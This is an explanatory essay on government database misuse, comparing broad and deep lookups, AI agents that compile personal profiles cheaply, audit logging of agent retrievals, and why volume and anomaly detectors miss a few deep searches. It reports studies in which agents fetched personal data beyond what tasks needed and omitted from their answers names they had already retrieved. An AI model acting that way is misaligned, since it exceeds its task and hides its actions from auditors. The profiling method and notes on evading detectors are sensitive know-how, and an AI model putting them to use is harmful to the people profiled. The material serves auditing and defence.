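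Breadth causes harm in other ways. An official who copies 50,000 addresses can sell or lose them, and some will belong to people who are hiding from someone. An official who lists every car outside a mosque on Fridays needs only that one fact to discriminate against all their owners. Broad searches can also frighten people whose records nobody has opened. Sotomayor noted in *Jones* that people associate and speak less freely when they know the government may be watching.

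Breadth and depth can each make the other more useful. An official might search widely for people with something to hide and then compile profiles of the most promising few.

### Whether one profile can outweigh thousands of lookups

Whether Official A's or Official B's misuse is worse depends partly on facts and partly on how one thinks about harm. Suppose that harms add up, that one idle plate lookup in 100,000 leads to serious harm, and that one hostile profile in 20 does. A's 3,000 lookups would then be expected to cause 0.03 serious harms and B's single profile 0.05, so B's misuse is worse. If one idle lookup in 10,000 leads to serious harm instead, A's total rises to 0.3, six times B's. These rates are invented, and real ones would be hard to measure because many victims never learn that anyone looked them up.

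Some philosophers reject this kind of addition when the harms differ greatly in size. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped in severe pain at a television station while it broadcasts a World Cup match. He argues that the station should interrupt the broadcast to rescue him, however many viewers would miss the game. By similar reasoning, no number of drivers' mild grievances about plate lookups could outweigh one woman's fear of being attacked at home. On this view, B's misuse is clearly worse, provided the drivers' grievances really are mild.

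Someone who thinks of misuse as a violation of rights might say that an official wrongs every person whose record he opens without a proper reason, even if nothing comes of it. By that count, A has wronged 3,000 people and B only one. US tax law comes close to this view by punishing wilful browsing itself. But a rights view can still treat some violations as worse than others, and most people would probably think it worse to reconstruct someone's private life than to check who owns a car.

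The likely harm also depends on the official's purpose. Someone who gathers 12 kinds of record on a former partner has shown a sustained interest in her, while someone who checks passing cars may forget each driver within the hour. When one official misuses data for private reasons, a single hostile profile can therefore plausibly do more harm than thousands of idle lookups. It is much less likely to do more harm than thousands of lookups by an official who is compiling a list to sell or picking out the members of one religion.

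## How AI changes the cost of a profile and the trace it leaves

An official can compile a profile without AI, but it takes time. If official B took three minutes to open each of 12 records on a former partner, collecting them would take 36 minutes, and piecing them together might take the rest of the evening. An AI agent could reduce this to one typed request and a short wait. It would also change what a reviewer later finds in the access log, because the agent would run the searches instead of B.

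### How an agent compiles a profile

The best measurements of cost come from public data, where researchers can test agents on people who have agreed to it. Chen and colleagues built an agent that starts with a person's name and their workplace or university. It then repeats five steps:

1. Search: a language model writes search queries based on what it already has about the person and what is missing.
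2. Filter: it scores short previews of the results, so that it reads only the promising pages in full.
3. Match: it checks that each page concerns the right person and not somebody with the same name.
4. Reconcile: it adds new facts to the profile, replaces outdated ones and deletes any that better evidence contradicts.
5. Infer: it draws conclusions from facts in different sources and notes the remaining gaps, which shape the next round of searches.

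This differs from an ordinary web search because the agent searches repeatedly, and each fact can suggest where to look next. For one volunteer, the agent went from a personal homepage to a social media account about hobbies. The posts included locations: cafés near a workplace in one city, another city at weekends, and expensive restaurants in both. The agent used these to work out the volunteer's weekly journey, where the family home was, and roughly how wealthy the volunteer was. The volunteer confirmed all of it and was shocked, because no single source contained it.

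### What the profiling experiment found

In the main experiment, the agent profiled 30 researchers who had consented, all of them first authors of papers at a recent computer science conference. Three PhD students in computer science did the same job by hand. The researchers then checked the facts manually. The averages per person were as follows:

| Who compiled the profile | Facts found | Accuracy | Correct facts (approx.) | Minutes |
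|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 89 | 21 |
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 80 | 13.5 |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 65 | 5 |
| Agent using Qwen3 | 19 | 78% | 15 | 2 |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 15 | 18 |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent found about six times as many correct facts as the students for less than $3 a person. It was slightly slower, but no person had to do the work.

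The paper's abstract reports more than 90% accuracy within 10 minutes for under $3, but not every model in the table achieved this. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind the $3 figure, took 21 minutes, and GPT-4.1 met neither the time nor the accuracy figure. Only GPT-4o met both. The abstract's time and accuracy do match a second study, in which the agent used GPT-4.1 to profile 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations. It took about six minutes each and found 68 facts, 92% of which the volunteers confirmed.

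The agent's sixfold lead in facts probably exaggerates how much more it learned. The students drew on slightly more web pages than the agent did with Gemini 2.5 Pro (14.6 against 12.8), so the gap came mostly from how many facts each took from a page. The researchers counted each of the smallest pieces of information they could verify as a separate fact. A person writing a profile by hand is likely to leave out most of someone's minor publications and old job titles, which a stalker would not need.

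At 93% accuracy, each profile also contains about seven false statements. Official B, who used to live with the target, would spot many of them, but an official profiling a journalist he had never met would not. He might then act against the journalist because of something that happened to someone else.

The experiment was also limited to public data. The researchers chose academics because academics leave so much of it, and they therefore describe the results as a likely upper bound on exposure. But the models tested are now old. Current ones are much more capable and would probably find more about the same 30 people. The models rarely refused to take part, although GPT-4o refused in 30% of runs.

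### Newer and cheaper results

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) found similar costs in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose real names were known, removed the identifying details from summaries of their posts, and asked an AI agent to identify them. The agent named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly. It cost $1 to $4 per person and took minutes, while an investigator might need hours. The researchers argue that models use the same clues as a skilled investigator and that the main change is the cost. They conclude that "practical obscurity", the protection that the US Supreme Court saw in scattered paper records, no longer covers people who post under pseudonyms.

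The lowest price is in *Social-HUMINT* (Casoria and Romano, 2026), whose agents profiled 14 volunteers from their LinkedIn and Facebook pages for 14 to 18 cents each, in about eight and a half minutes. About 98% of the facts they extracted were correct. The task was much easier than searching the whole web, so this is not evidence that prices fell by nine-tenths within a year. The agents did worst on the volunteer with the most material, recording only 12 of that person's 28 professional certificates, so a cheap model can evidently still do poorly on long files.

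Casoria and Romano also tested how useful such a profile would be to someone who wanted to manipulate its subject. They asked each volunteer to rank sets of four options drawn from the profile, on topics such as career, communication style and interests. The software predicted the volunteer's first choice about 52% of the time, against 25% by chance. It was most accurate on communication style and least accurate on interests. The study was small and measured stated preferences, and nobody tried to deceive the volunteers, but it suggests that a profile can help someone decide how to approach a person as well as find their address.

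### What carries over to state records

None of these experiments used state records, so any conclusion about official B is an inference. On the web, much of the agent's work is finding pages and checking that they concern the right person. Inside a government, there are few databases, and their records usually carry a licence, taxpayer or case number. Two records with the same number belong to the same person unless someone has made a mistake. Matching is still harder between agencies that use different numbers, and in police reports that give only a name and a rough age.

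This makes a profile from state records cheaper than one from the web, but it also leaves less for AI to do. An ordinary program without a language model could fetch 12 records by number. A language model can also read free text, such as an officer's notes on a domestic dispute, and find a routine in thousands of plate-reader sightings. It also lets an official who can't program, and who may not know which databases exist, ask for all of this in plain English.

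For one target, AI saves perhaps an evening's work. Having to do that work would hardly deter someone obsessed with a former partner, who might have compiled the profile by hand anyway. The saving could matter more to an official with a passing grudge, who would not spend an evening on it but might type a one-sentence request.

Few officials can see every kind of record, so besides spending time and money, B might have to ask a friend in the tax office or the licensing department for some of the 12. The friend could refuse, or remember the request when an investigator called. If the agency connects those databases to a system B can already use, then with or without AI, B no longer needs the friend for any records the agency lets B's account reach.

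### Linked systems in use and under construction

One linked system is the Palantir software in the German case. A more recent one is ELITE, another Palantir tool, which US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used since June 2025. According to *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, an entry in the Department of Homeland Security's list of its AI systems, the language models only extract addresses from documents such as rap sheets and warrants. The department concluded that ELITE was not a "high-impact" use of AI, partly because officers check the addresses before acting on them.

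Journalists who obtained internal material describe a much broader tool. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* reports that it puts potential deportation targets on a map and opens a dossier on each one. The dossier includes a score for how likely the person is to live at the address given. 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* adds that the scores draw on data from the Department of Health and Human Services and other agencies.

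The two descriptions are compatible. Ordinary software can assemble most of a dossier from linked databases, while a language model fills in a current address from an old warrant. But someone who read only the official entry could easily miss that the tool produces profiles. ICE's use of ELITE is also agency policy rather than misuse by one official, but an officer with a login and a private motive might open a dossier that no colleague had asked for.

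Official lists are also incomplete. The department's 2025 list was its first to include Palantir, FedScoop notes, although people had long believed the company was a supplier. The department's inspector general found in February 2025 that the department had at first left out 66 uses of AI, including ICE's facial recognition system, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

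Italy's Interior Ministry is building a system that links more kinds of record. The project, Police-One, has a budget of €82.7 million and will give each person a unique code that connects their files. Cimmarusti's *Databases, Viminale rewrites police identification* lists the sources: convictions from the Justice Ministry, police records, fingerprints and facial images, tax and other financial data, driving licences, the register of residents, residence permits, and whether the person is in the national DNA database. Officers will be able to search by name, document, fingerprint, face or genetic profile, and to check identities in the street on a mobile device. The system will update a person's file after every police operation.

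Police have good reason to want linked records. The mafia boss Matteo Messina Denaro used to pass through checkpoints in Sicily under another man's name, and a fingerprint check against linked records would have made that much harder. Cimmarusti describes a linked database but not an AI agent that officers could use to search it. Still, the shared code would match records for any agent the ministry later connected to the database, and an officer might see eight kinds of record on one person after a single search.

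### One request and many retrievals

When officials search by hand, each lookup usually corresponds to something they typed. With an agent, one typed request can lead to many lookups that the official didn't type. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested how well agents could name the people behind 822 invented interview transcripts, each based on a real person. They allowed up to 10 searches per transcript and 15 web addresses per search, so one request could return up to 150 results. The best models named nearly half of the people.

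Suppose B asks an agent to compile everything on the former partner, and the agent makes 40 retrievals to collect 12 kinds of record, including some repeats and dead ends. What a reviewer sees depends on how the agency designed the log:

| What the log records | What a reviewer sees | What the reviewer cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Only the request | B's name, the time and the wording | Which records the agent opened |
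| Each retrieval, under B's name | 40 entries about one woman within a few minutes | What B asked for |
| Each retrieval, under the agent's own account | 40 entries, mixed with those the agent made for other staff | Who asked |
| Only the software's own account | A summary of what the agent did | Anything the summary leaves out |
| The request and each retrieval, with a shared reference number | What B asked for and everything the agent opened as a result | Why B wanted it |

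The choice also changes every measure in the auditor's calculations. If the agency counts requests, B's profile adds 1 to an ordinary month of 400 lookups, which is even less visible than the 12 B would have added by hand. If it counts retrievals, B's profile adds 40, but colleagues who use the agent properly also make far more retrievals. Four hundred proper requests with 40 retrievals each come to 16,000, so a limit of 1,000 would stop the whole office from working. The agency would have to raise the limit, and B's 40 would again be too small to notice in the total.

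### Why the software's own account is not enough

Although an agent's summary is the easiest record to read, it is the least reliable one to audit. In one test, Wen and Li instructed the models to protect people's privacy, and many of the answers left out the person's name. But in 37% of those answers, the agent had already retrieved the name during its searches. Someone who audited only the answers would have concluded that the agent never found these people.

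The same gap would matter if B's agent opened the woman's tax return, found nothing of interest and left it out of the profile, because the improper lookup would still have happened. Systems without AI have had a similar problem. For example, the use of an FBI search filter went unrecorded.

Agents can also open more data than anyone asked for. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents 1,182 routine tasks involving invented personal records. Every task could be completed without opening anything unnecessary. In a typical example, a task needed a single vital sign, such as a patient's pulse, but the agent also fetched the patient's national identity number and home address. The agents took data they didn't need in 7% to 52% of cases, depending on the model. Those that completed more tasks generally took more unnecessary data too, though GPT-5.1 was a partial exception.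 The researchers built some of the tasks around tempting files, so these rates don't show how often this would happen in a real office. They also tested only models from 2025 or earlier.

A log of retrievals can therefore make an innocent official look guilty to a reviewer. A clerk who asked for one person's current address might appear to have gathered six kinds of record on them. A guilty official also gains a plausible excuse, because B could say that the agent opened the other 11 records by itself. The reviewer needs the wording of the request to tell these cases apart.

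When the agency keeps the wording of requests, an agent can leave better evidence than a manual search. Searching by hand, B might have entered "follow-up enquiry" 12 times in several databases on different days, and no entry would have mentioned the others. A request to compile everything on a named woman, including where she lives and who lives with her, states the whole aim in one sentence. A detective could have written the same sentence about a suspect, so it doesn't prove misuse. But it shows the reviewer more clearly than any count of lookups that somebody wanted a full profile.

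### Whose name goes in the log

A log of both the request and the retrievals is of little use unless a reviewer can match the retrievals to the request. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proves that ordinary audit logs cannot, in general, show which actions belong to one delegated task.

 

Suppose B and a detective both use the agent at 2.06 pm. Through one shared account, it opens the licence record of B's former partner, then a suspect's licence record, then the former partner's address history. The times and order of the entries don't show whose request led to which lookup. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* proposes software between the agent and the databases that links each retrieval to its original request as it happens, without reading the request's wording or the records.

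The problem grows when agents pass work to one another. B's agent might ask an agent at the licensing department for a photograph, and the department's log might record only the agent that called. To make such requests traceable, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that each log entry include a reference number for the original request, another for the task that led to the current one, and the verified identity of the calling agent. Its sample entry lists the agents but has no separate field for the person who started the request. An agency would need to record that person too, or a reviewer could trace the request only to a piece of software.

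Several other proposals overlap heavily on what else to record. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) would connect the request to the permission behind it, the tools the agent used and the data it touched. *Auditable Agents* (2026) warns that a log of prompts and tool names can still fail an audit if it omits who made the request or which categories of data the agent reached, and depth can't be measured without those categories. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping the trail coherent across organisations. Police, tax and licensing departments that share an agent would have to decide who that is before anyone needs the log.

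*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards agency, has identified two remaining gaps in official standards. One is the integrity of the audit trail, including protection against tampering by the agents. The other is non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that the person responsible can't credibly deny an action. Such evidence would have to refute denials like B's excuse that the agent acted by itself.

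A fuller log also creates a privacy risk. If it stores everything the agent retrieved and wrote, it contains a second copy of the woman's profile, which anyone with access to the log can read. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests encrypting sensitive fields, restricting access by purpose and controlling how long the agency keeps the data. To measure depth, a reviewer needs only the kind of record and the person it concerned, so the log can omit the address itself.

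### Conclusions that no database contains

Even a complete list of retrievals leaves out what the agent inferred. If the agent worked out when the woman was likely to be at home alone, the list would show only which records it had opened.

Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of research on agents and privacy, found that existing protections cover this kind of problem poorly. They distinguish inference, in which someone deduces a fact that the agent never stated, from composition, which is the aggregation problem across several answers that each follow the rules. Composition, and inference that builds up over a session, were the risks addressed by the fewest protections, which were also among the least developed.

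Most of the research in the survey concerns people who try to extract data from an agent without permission, such as an outsider who hides instructions in a web page. B is a harder case in one respect, because B is the agent's proper user and has permission to open each record. Access control, which the survey treats as the main protection, would therefore allow all 12 lookups.

The only technique the survey found that addresses both risks is information-flow control, which attaches a label to each piece of data and keeps it attached through every later step. An agency could let an agent use a home address in one answer and a pattern of car journeys in another, but block any answer that combined them until a supervisor approved it. Detectives would need the same approval, so the agency would have to decide which combinations justify the delay. Lahjouji and Colaco rate the technique as still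 emerging. They also found no test that takes an agent through databases, documents, memory and messages to other agents under a single privacy policy, so an agency that bought such a system would have little evidence of how well it worked. They rate auditing as mature, but note that it observes violations instead of preventing them.

### Whether depth and breadth will merge

If AI makes one profile cheap, it makes thousands cheap too. At 16 cents each, profiles of all 3,000 drivers whose plates official A looked up would cost $480. At $3 each they would cost $9,000, which is more than most people would spend on idle curiosity but very little for a government department. A might then profile each of the 3,000 drivers in as much depth as B did, and the distinction between the two officials would matter much less.

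The research supports this argument. Besides their agent, Lermen and colleagues built a faster system that shortlists possible matches from a large set of people using a comparison that takes little computation, then applies more intensive reasoning only to the shortlist. When they set it to be right 99% of the time, it linked 45% of Hacker News accounts to the correct LinkedIn profile, while an older method linked 0.1%. An official could use the same approach to screen a whole town and compile full profiles only of the people who looked vulnerable. ELITE already combines breadth and depth by providing a map of many people and a dossier on each.

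But this kind of merging makes misuse easier to catch. A's 3,000 full profiles would appear as 36,000 lookups if the log counted each retrieval. Making profiles easier to compile doesn't widen the search of an official who cares about only one person, such as a stalker pursuing a former partner or someone with a grudge against a journalist or rival.

Easier profiling may instead widen a narrow search a little. B might once have profiled only the former partner, but an agent could just as easily profile 12 of her relatives, friends and neighbours too. Those 13 profiles would be well within the limit of 1,000 lookups, which is enough for 50 profiles.

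Linked systems could also hide depth altogether. If an agency's software has already compiled a profile of everyone in its files, the agency has done the broad and deep work as official policy before any official logs in. B would then open one finished profile, which would count as a depth of 1, as a rap sheet does, unless the log listed the kinds of record inside it.

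## How volume limits and anomaly detection work, and why a few deep lookups can pass

Officials in one state can make millions of lookups a year, far more than auditors could read, so an agency needs software to choose which log entries a person will check. The simplest kind counts each official's lookups and flags high totals. A more elaborate kind, anomaly detection, flags behaviour that differs from a user's own past or from that of colleagues. Either would easily flag official A's 3,000 extra number plates or official C's 2,000 searches for one car. Official B's 12 records on a former partner are much harder to detect, largely because there are so few of them.

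### A fixed limit

A volume threshold is a number of lookups above which a system blocks a search, sends it for review or requires approval. The agency sets a limit for a given period, such as the 1,000 a month in the earlier example, and the software counts each official's lookups and compares the total with the limit. A limit can also apply to one large request, as with the FBI's rule for batches of 100 or more search terms.

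Fixed limits are easy to explain to staff, and they work from the first day, before the software has any history to learn from. They can also stop misuse while it is happening. If an official tried to copy 50,000 addresses, a limit that blocked further searches after the first 1,000 would protect the other 49,000.

The main weakness of a single volume limit is that it has to suit people with very different jobs. If an emergency dispatcher makes 900 lookups in a busy month, a limit much below 1,000 would get in the way. But under a limit of 1,000, a licensing clerk who normally makes 40 could add 960 improper ones. B's lookups stay below the limit, and each is legitimate by itself. Henshaw and Karmakar (2026) point out in *From Noise to Signal* that rule-based tools can miss both kinds of activity.

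### A baseline from the official's own past

An agency can instead set a separate alarm for each official. The software takes the official's monthly totals for, say, the past year. It calculates their mean and their standard deviation, which measures how far the totals typically fall from the mean. It then scores the latest month:

score = (this month's lookups − usual mean) ÷ standard deviation

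Suppose A, B and C each have a mean of 400 proper lookups a month and a standard deviation of 80. An alarm set at three standard deviations above the mean sounds at 640. In a month that was otherwise average, the three would score as follows:

| Official | Improper lookups | Month's total | Score | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | 3,400 | 37.5 | Yes |
| B | 12 | 412 | 0.15 | No |
| C | 2,000 | 2,400 | 25 | Yes |

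B's extra lookups barely change the odds of an alarm. If monthly totals follow a bell curve, an honest official exceeds 640 lookups about once in 740 months, and one who makes 12 extra lookups a month does so about once in 460. B could therefore compile a profile every month for an average of 38 years before setting off the alarm.

The wait would be even longer if the software treated the improper lookups as part of B's normal work. Axelsson warned in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that a user can train such a system to treat illegitimate activity as normal. If C had been searching for the same car 2,000 times a month since before the agency installed the software, C's mean would be 2,400 and the next 2,000 searches would score zero. The same could have happened with John Hunt, the Minnesota manager whose searches went on for nearly five years.

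### Comparison with colleagues

Comparing officials with their colleagues catches C. The software uses the same formula, but takes the mean and standard deviation from people in the same role. Suppose C's colleagues also average 400 lookups a month, with a standard deviation of 150 because people differ from one another more than one person varies from month to month. C's 2,400 lookups then score 13.3, however long the habit has lasted. B is even harder to detect than before, because 12 extra lookups now raise the score by only 0.08.

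The result depends heavily on who counts as a colleague. If the agency compares detectives with patrol officers, it will flag the detectives every month. If it compares three people in a specialist unit with one another, one person's holiday can shift the average. In an office where half the staff look up people in the news, the average already includes the misuse, and the other half might look unusually inactive.

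### A learned outlier score

The methods so far use one number for each official. An isolation forest can use many numbers at once. It relies on the idea that, as Liu (2017), in *Anomaly detection using isolation*, puts it, anomalies are few in number and different from normal data, which makes them easy to separate from everything else. The method works in five steps:

1. Describe each official's month with several numbers, such as total lookups, people searched and the share of lookups made at night.
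2. Take a random sample of these descriptions, pick one of the numbers at random, and split the sample at a random point between the lowest and highest values.
3. Keep splitting each part in the same way until every official is alone.
4. Repeat the process with many samples, and average the number of splits needed to isolate each official.
5. Convert the average into a score, *s* = 2^(−*h*/*c*), where *h* is the official's average number of splits and *c* is the number expected for a sample of that size.

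An official who takes the expected number of splits to isolate scores 0.5, and one who takes far fewer scores close to 1. Suppose A's colleagues all make between 160 and 640 lookups a month. A random split on total lookups can fall anywhere from 160 to A's 3,400, and 85% of the time it falls above 640 and isolates A immediately. B's 412 lookups are near the middle of the colleagues' range, so separating B from everyone else takes many splits.

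The choice of numbers in step 1 therefore matters more than the algorithm. If they all describe volume, B will look ordinary. If one of them is the highest count of record types the official gathered on any one person, B's 12 could stand out. But the forest picks a number at random for each split, so if the agency supplied 20 numbers, only about one split in 20 would use that one.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested both kinds of detector on a simulated technology company with 200 employees and 26 types of attack. An isolation forest detected 36% of the attacks, with 270 false alarms a day. Baselines of normal behaviour for each person, device and service detected 56%, with 317 false alarms a day. When Canale allowed each method only ten false alarms a day, the forest detected 3% and the baselines 7%.

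### The argument that deep searches can pass

The case for thinking that these methods can miss someone like B has four premises:

1. A profile needs few lookups.
2. Each of those lookups resembles ordinary work.
3. The detector scores counts or departures from habit.
4. If the agency lowers the alarm level enough to catch a dozen extra lookups, false alarms swamp its reviewers.

If the first three premises hold, B's score will look like an honest colleague's. The fourth premise is that the agency can't solve this by making the detector more sensitive. With the baseline above, the agency would have to set the alarm at 412 lookups to catch B in an average month, and an honest official reaches that total in about 44% of months. In an agency with 11,000 users, roughly the number on the Minnesota website, the alarm would flag about 4,800 honest people every month.

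The conclusion is only that deep searches *can* pass. A month's total is a very crude signal, and a detector that judged each lookup separately could do much better. It would still face a problem that has little to do with how sophisticated it is.

### The base-rate calculation

The base rate is the share of all lookups that are misuse. Suppose officials make 4 million lookups a year, about as many as on the Minnesota website, and 240 of them are misuse. The base rate is then 0.006%. Suppose also that a detector flags 90% of the improper lookups and raises false alarms on 1% of the proper ones.

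- True flags: 90% of 240 = 216
- False alarms: 1% of 3,999,760 = about 40,000
- Share of flags that are true: 216 ÷ about 40,200 = 0.5%

Only about one flag in 186 points to misuse, even though the detector is right about 99% of the lookups. Proper lookups are so much more common that 1% of them far outnumber nearly all of the improper ones. The general formula is:

share of flags that are true = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

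Axelsson applied this result to computer security. In his example, a small network produces a million log records a day and has two break-ins, each affecting ten records. Even if the detector catches every break-in, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means only about 2% of alarms are real. He also showed that the false-alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate. At one false alarm per 100,000 records, cutting detection from 100% to 70% lowers the share of real alarms only from 66% to 58%. Erbacher (2022) argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the problem remains and that people in the field still lack a clear idea of how low a "low" false-alarm rate has to be.

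For the 4 million lookups, the answer is very low:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a year | True flags | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40,000 | 216 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 4,000 | 216 | 5% |
| 0.01% | 400 | 216 | 35% |
| 0.0003% | 12 | 216 | 95% |

The table is optimistic because it assumes 90% detection throughout. In practice, an agency that raises the alarm threshold to avoid false alarms will also miss more misuse. The figure of 240 is also invented, and nobody knows the true figure for any large database. If it were ten times higher, about 5% of flags would be true at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

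### How many flags reviewers can handle

Reviewing 40,000 flags a year, or about 110 a day, might be manageable. At ten minutes per flag, the work would require about four full-time staff, which a state with 11,000 users could afford. If each flag took an hour because the reviewer had to find the case file and call a supervisor, it would require about 24.

Reviewers' attention is probably a bigger obstacle than cost. Because 99.5% of flags would be false, a reviewer who spent ten minutes on each would work for 31 hours on average to find one real case, and might well have stopped looking carefully by then. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested to him that most operators lose faith in an alarm when half of its warnings are false.

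Reviewers who lose patience with an alarm may narrow it. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, studied nine years of changes to a public collection of rules for detecting cyberattacks. When a rule raised too many false alarms, its maintainers usually added an exclusion, such as one that made the rule ignore a harmless program. They added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them only 304 times, and about 87% of exclusions were still in force three years later. Each exclusion may have been sensible when they added it. A police force tired of false alarms about detectives could likewise exempt them all from an alarm on deep searches, and the alarm would then miss a detective who looked someone up because of a grudge.

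An agency can raise the share of flags that are correct by reviewing officials instead of individual lookups. Suppose the 240 improper lookups came from 20 of the 11,000 officials, each compiling one profile from 12 records. If the detector evaluated each official once a year, with the same 90% and 1% rates, it would flag 18 guilty officials and about 110 innocent ones. About 14% of the flags would be correct, and 128 people is a manageable number to investigate.

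A 1% false-alarm rate is much harder to achieve for a person's whole year than for one lookup. The average user in this example makes about 364 lookups a year. If each proper lookup had an independent 1% chance of raising a flag, 97% of honest officials would be flagged at least once. The detector would therefore have to weigh the whole year's evidence together rather than flag anyone with a single suspicious lookup.

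Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation*, tested an isolation forest on part of CERT, a widely used set of simulated company logs. The data covered 252 employees over 501 days. The isolation forest was very poor at identifying the days on which someone misbehaved, but it flagged 90% of the guilty employees, and 46% of the people it flagged were guilty. Guilty employees were much more common in this data than they would be in most police forces, so the 46% would not apply to them.

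### Misusers who stand out anyway

The first two premises describe a careful misuser who gathers each record once, during working hours, but some people are less disciplined. A profile shows where someone lives and what she usually does, but a stalker who wants to know where she is tonight has to search again, and may do so compulsively. C's 2,000 searches would trigger almost any alert.

The baseline score would not catch repetition on a smaller scale. Spread evenly over a year, 100 searches like those Dorie Jessen accused her former fiancé of making would add about eight a month and change the score by only 0.1. To catch them, the agency would have to count how often an official searches for the same person and compare that with what the job normally requires.

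Timing can also reveal misuse. Hunt made most of his queries while off duty, and an agency could have noticed this without any statistics by comparing its query log with its staff rota. The same check would miss B if B waited until the next shift. An agency can also check whether a lookup has a case behind it, but that is a different kind of audit because it tests the reason for the lookup.

How much B's lookups resemble ordinary work depends on B's job. Suppose the detector scores depth the way it scored volume, using the most kinds of record B gathers on any one person in a month. If B is a patrol officer whose monthly maximum averages two kinds, with a standard deviation of one, B's 12 kinds score 10, well past an alarm threshold of three. If B is a detective whose maximum averages ten, with a standard deviation of three, the same 12 kinds score only 0.67. A depth baseline would therefore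 easily catch a patrol officer or clerk who did this, but would rarely catch a detective.

AI agents could weaken this baseline because they often retrieve more than a task needs. If an agent opens a dozen kinds of record whenever a patrol officer asks for an address, a depth of 12 becomes normal for every officer. The agency would have to limit what the agent retrieves for routine requests, or measure depth by what officials ask for.

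### Detectors that measure something other than volume

The third premise is true of many detectors, but an agency can choose what its detector measures. In a small example from Canale, every method that kept to the limit on false alarms at first missed thefts of data that were visible in only one log, such as someone reading a whole database table. Canale then added a baseline for how much each person normally reads from each table at each hour of the day. It found 29 of the 39 missed cases with no extra false alarms. This shows that a detector can fail simply because it isn't set up to measure the right quantity, but it is weak evidence about unfamiliar attacks, because Canale wrote the baseline after seeing what the other methods had missed.

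The strongest evidence against the third premise comes from Google. In *Facade*, Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) describe a system that the company has used since 2018 against misuse by its own staff. They make much the same argument as above, that volume-based detection catches someone who copies many documents but misses someone who takes a single valuable one.

Facade looks at how well an employee and a record fit together. It represents each record by the people who have opened it before, and each employee by the people they work with, using shared meetings, code reviews, managers and budgets. Google trained it on a year of ordinary activity, which provided real pairs of employees and records, and on false pairs made by matching employees with other people's records at random. In effect, the system estimates a ratio called lift:

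lift = how often this kind of employee opens this kind of record ÷ how often they would do so by chance

A low lift is suspicious. If an accountant opens the design of an unreleased phone, and nobody the accountant works with has ever opened it, the system can flag that one event even if the accountant opened nothing else that day.

To judge a longer period, Facade groups an employee's similar actions, takes the most suspicious one from each group and adds up their scores. Many different suspicious actions therefore raise the total much more than one action repeated a thousand times. This is almost the reverse of a volume threshold. C's 2,000 searches could count roughly once, while B's 12 kinds of record could count up to 12 times.

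Fifteen Google employees volunteered to test the system by trying for two weeks to find sensitive information outside their own work, such as plans for new hardware. They left nearly 1,000 suspicious events among the company's normal activity. Kantchelian and colleagues report a false-alarm rate below 0.01% for detecting the volunteers, and as low as 0.0003% for single events. At a rate of 0.0003%, the 4 million lookups would produce about 12 false alarms a year. Even if the detector caught only a tenth of the misuse at that rate, two-thirds of its flags would be correct.

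A police force could not count on results like these. Google employees work on particular projects, so a document from someone else's project stands out. A patrol officer may have a reason to look up anyone in town, and if B's former partner lives on B's beat, the lookup may appear to fit B's work perfectly. Facade also ignores the first access to any record, because the record has no earlier users to compare with. Many people's files in a state database may have no earlier users.

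The system also discards a suspicious event if several employees with similar colleagues did something similar around the same time, since they probably had a shared business reason. This works well at Google, but in a police database it could hide lookups that several people made out of curiosity about the same celebrity or murder victim.

Facade shows that a detector can catch improper lookups even when there are only a few, provided the organisation knows which records each employee has a reason to open. Detectives have assigned cases and tax staff have assigned taxpayers, so the approach would probably suit them better than it would suit patrol officers.

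### Waiting for more than one sign

Another way to reduce false alarms is to wait until several kinds of evidence agree. Kausar and colleagues compared a rule-based detector with one that did this, using employees' logins, file access, email and web use, and how far they differed from others in the same role. On the CERT data, false alarms fell from 79.7 a day to 6.3, but the share of guilty employees caught also fell, from 100% to 81%. In a separate simulation, a similar design took more than three times as long to confirm a case as a version that didn't require agreement, and a stalker could harm the victim in that time.

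Waiting for a second sign could also help B in particular. If B searches during working hours, in the usual systems and at the usual rate, the depth of the searches may be the only unusual sign. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) reports this problem in a test built around a simulated company. One of the three guilty employees only made the careless mistake of putting a password into shared code, so a rule that required two signs could never flag him. Flynt had to add a separate scanner for such cases.

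The same test shows how a short period can break up a pattern. The first stage examined logs seven days at a time, so an employee who copied files, compressed them and moved them out of the company on separate days could spread the theft across two periods, with too little in either to raise a flag. All ten language models in the test reconstructed the theft when a later stage gave them the employee's full history. A profile that B compiled over several months would be even harder to detect from one week of logs at a time.

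### Language models as first reviewers

The fourth premise holds only if people have to read the flags. A language model could read them first and pass on only the serious ones. Even at the highest price Canale paid, which was less than a cent per alert, checking all 40,000 flags would cost under $400 a year.

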